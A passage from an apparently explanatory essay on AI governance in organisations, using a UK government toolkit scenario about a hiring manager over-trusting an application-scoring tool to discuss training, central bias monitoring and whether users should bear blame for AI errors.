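Government Communications, the British government's communications service, wrote about these problems in *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) after introducing Assist, its own generative AI tool, to more than 200 public organisations. One of the toolkit's scenarios is close to the chatbot example. Sarah, a hiring manager, uses a tool that her organisation provides to score job applications. The rules require her to check each score. She reads the tool's explanations, finds them plausible and changes nothing. She assumes her employer would not have supplied the tool if it were unreliable.

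Training could show Sarah examples of plausible but wrong explanations, teach her which tasks the tool does badly, and have her score a few applications before seeing the tool's results. The training was optional in the scenario, so the simplest improvement would be to require it before she gets access to the tool.

A course cannot address other causes. If Sarah has an hour to review 40 applications, she will skim them no matter how well she understands the risk. If her manager dislikes delays, she may not want to report a doubt. The toolkit compares disclaimers and terms of use to nut warnings on food packaging, which even people with allergies often miss. Its scenarios are thought experiments, so they explain how things might go wrong but not how often they do.

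Bias is especially hard for one user to see. Suppose 20 men and 20 women with similar qualifications apply for Sarah's vacancy, and the tool picks six men and four women. Even if sex played no part in the ranking, a split at least this uneven would occur 72% of the time, so Sarah can't tell from it whether the tool is biased. But if the same tool handles 50 such vacancies across the organisation and selects 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a million times.

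Even with training, Sarah could not find this pattern in her own ten names, but a central team could find it in an afternoon if it had the records. That team should therefore be responsible for watching for discrimination. Sarah can still watch for mistakes about individuals, such as the tool overlooking an applicant's ten years of experience.

### Whether users should answer for their own uses

One reason to make users responsible is that they know things about their work that reviewers don't. A reviewer can see that an assistant summarises contracts, but not that tomorrow's negotiation depends on one clause in the summary. The user is also often the only person who sees an answer before it has an effect. If a central team took all the blame for mistakes, users would have less reason to check answers, and the team would have a strong reason to refuse anything unusual.

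Responsibility also comes with the job. An accountant who signs a false statement can't excuse it by saying a junior colleague prepared it, and it would be odd if a chatbot were a better excuse.

The objection is that a company can use this principle to shift blame to the person with the least information. The accountant chose to trust a colleague whose work they had seen for years, but a chatbot user may not know that the supplier changed the model last night, or that the same assistant has failed in three other departments. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

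Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts supports the objection. About 86% of testers approved a dangerous command, and the design of the approval step explains this better than individual carelessness does. Punishing a user whose approval led to damage would leave the next user just as likely to approve a dangerous command.

Blaming employees can also keep a company from getting the information it needs. Many employees already hide their AI use, and they will hide more if they could lose their jobs for reporting a mistake. European aviation law generally forbids employers from penalising staff for errors they report, except in cases of deliberate misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. A company could adopt the same rule for AI at very little cost.

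The objection is convincing for harms that users could not have foreseen or prevented. But a user should be held responsible for stating on the intake form that an assistant handles no customer data when they know it does, or for continuing to use a tool after a clear warning. In both cases, the user had the relevant information and could have acted on it.

In the recruitment example, the manager would be at fault if the company had told her not to rank applicants and the chatbot had reminded her when she pasted in the applications. If the company had given her the chatbot and told her only to "use AI responsibly", most of the fault would lie with whoever decided that this was enough. In either case, a rejected applicant should be able to complain to the company without finding out who typed the prompt.
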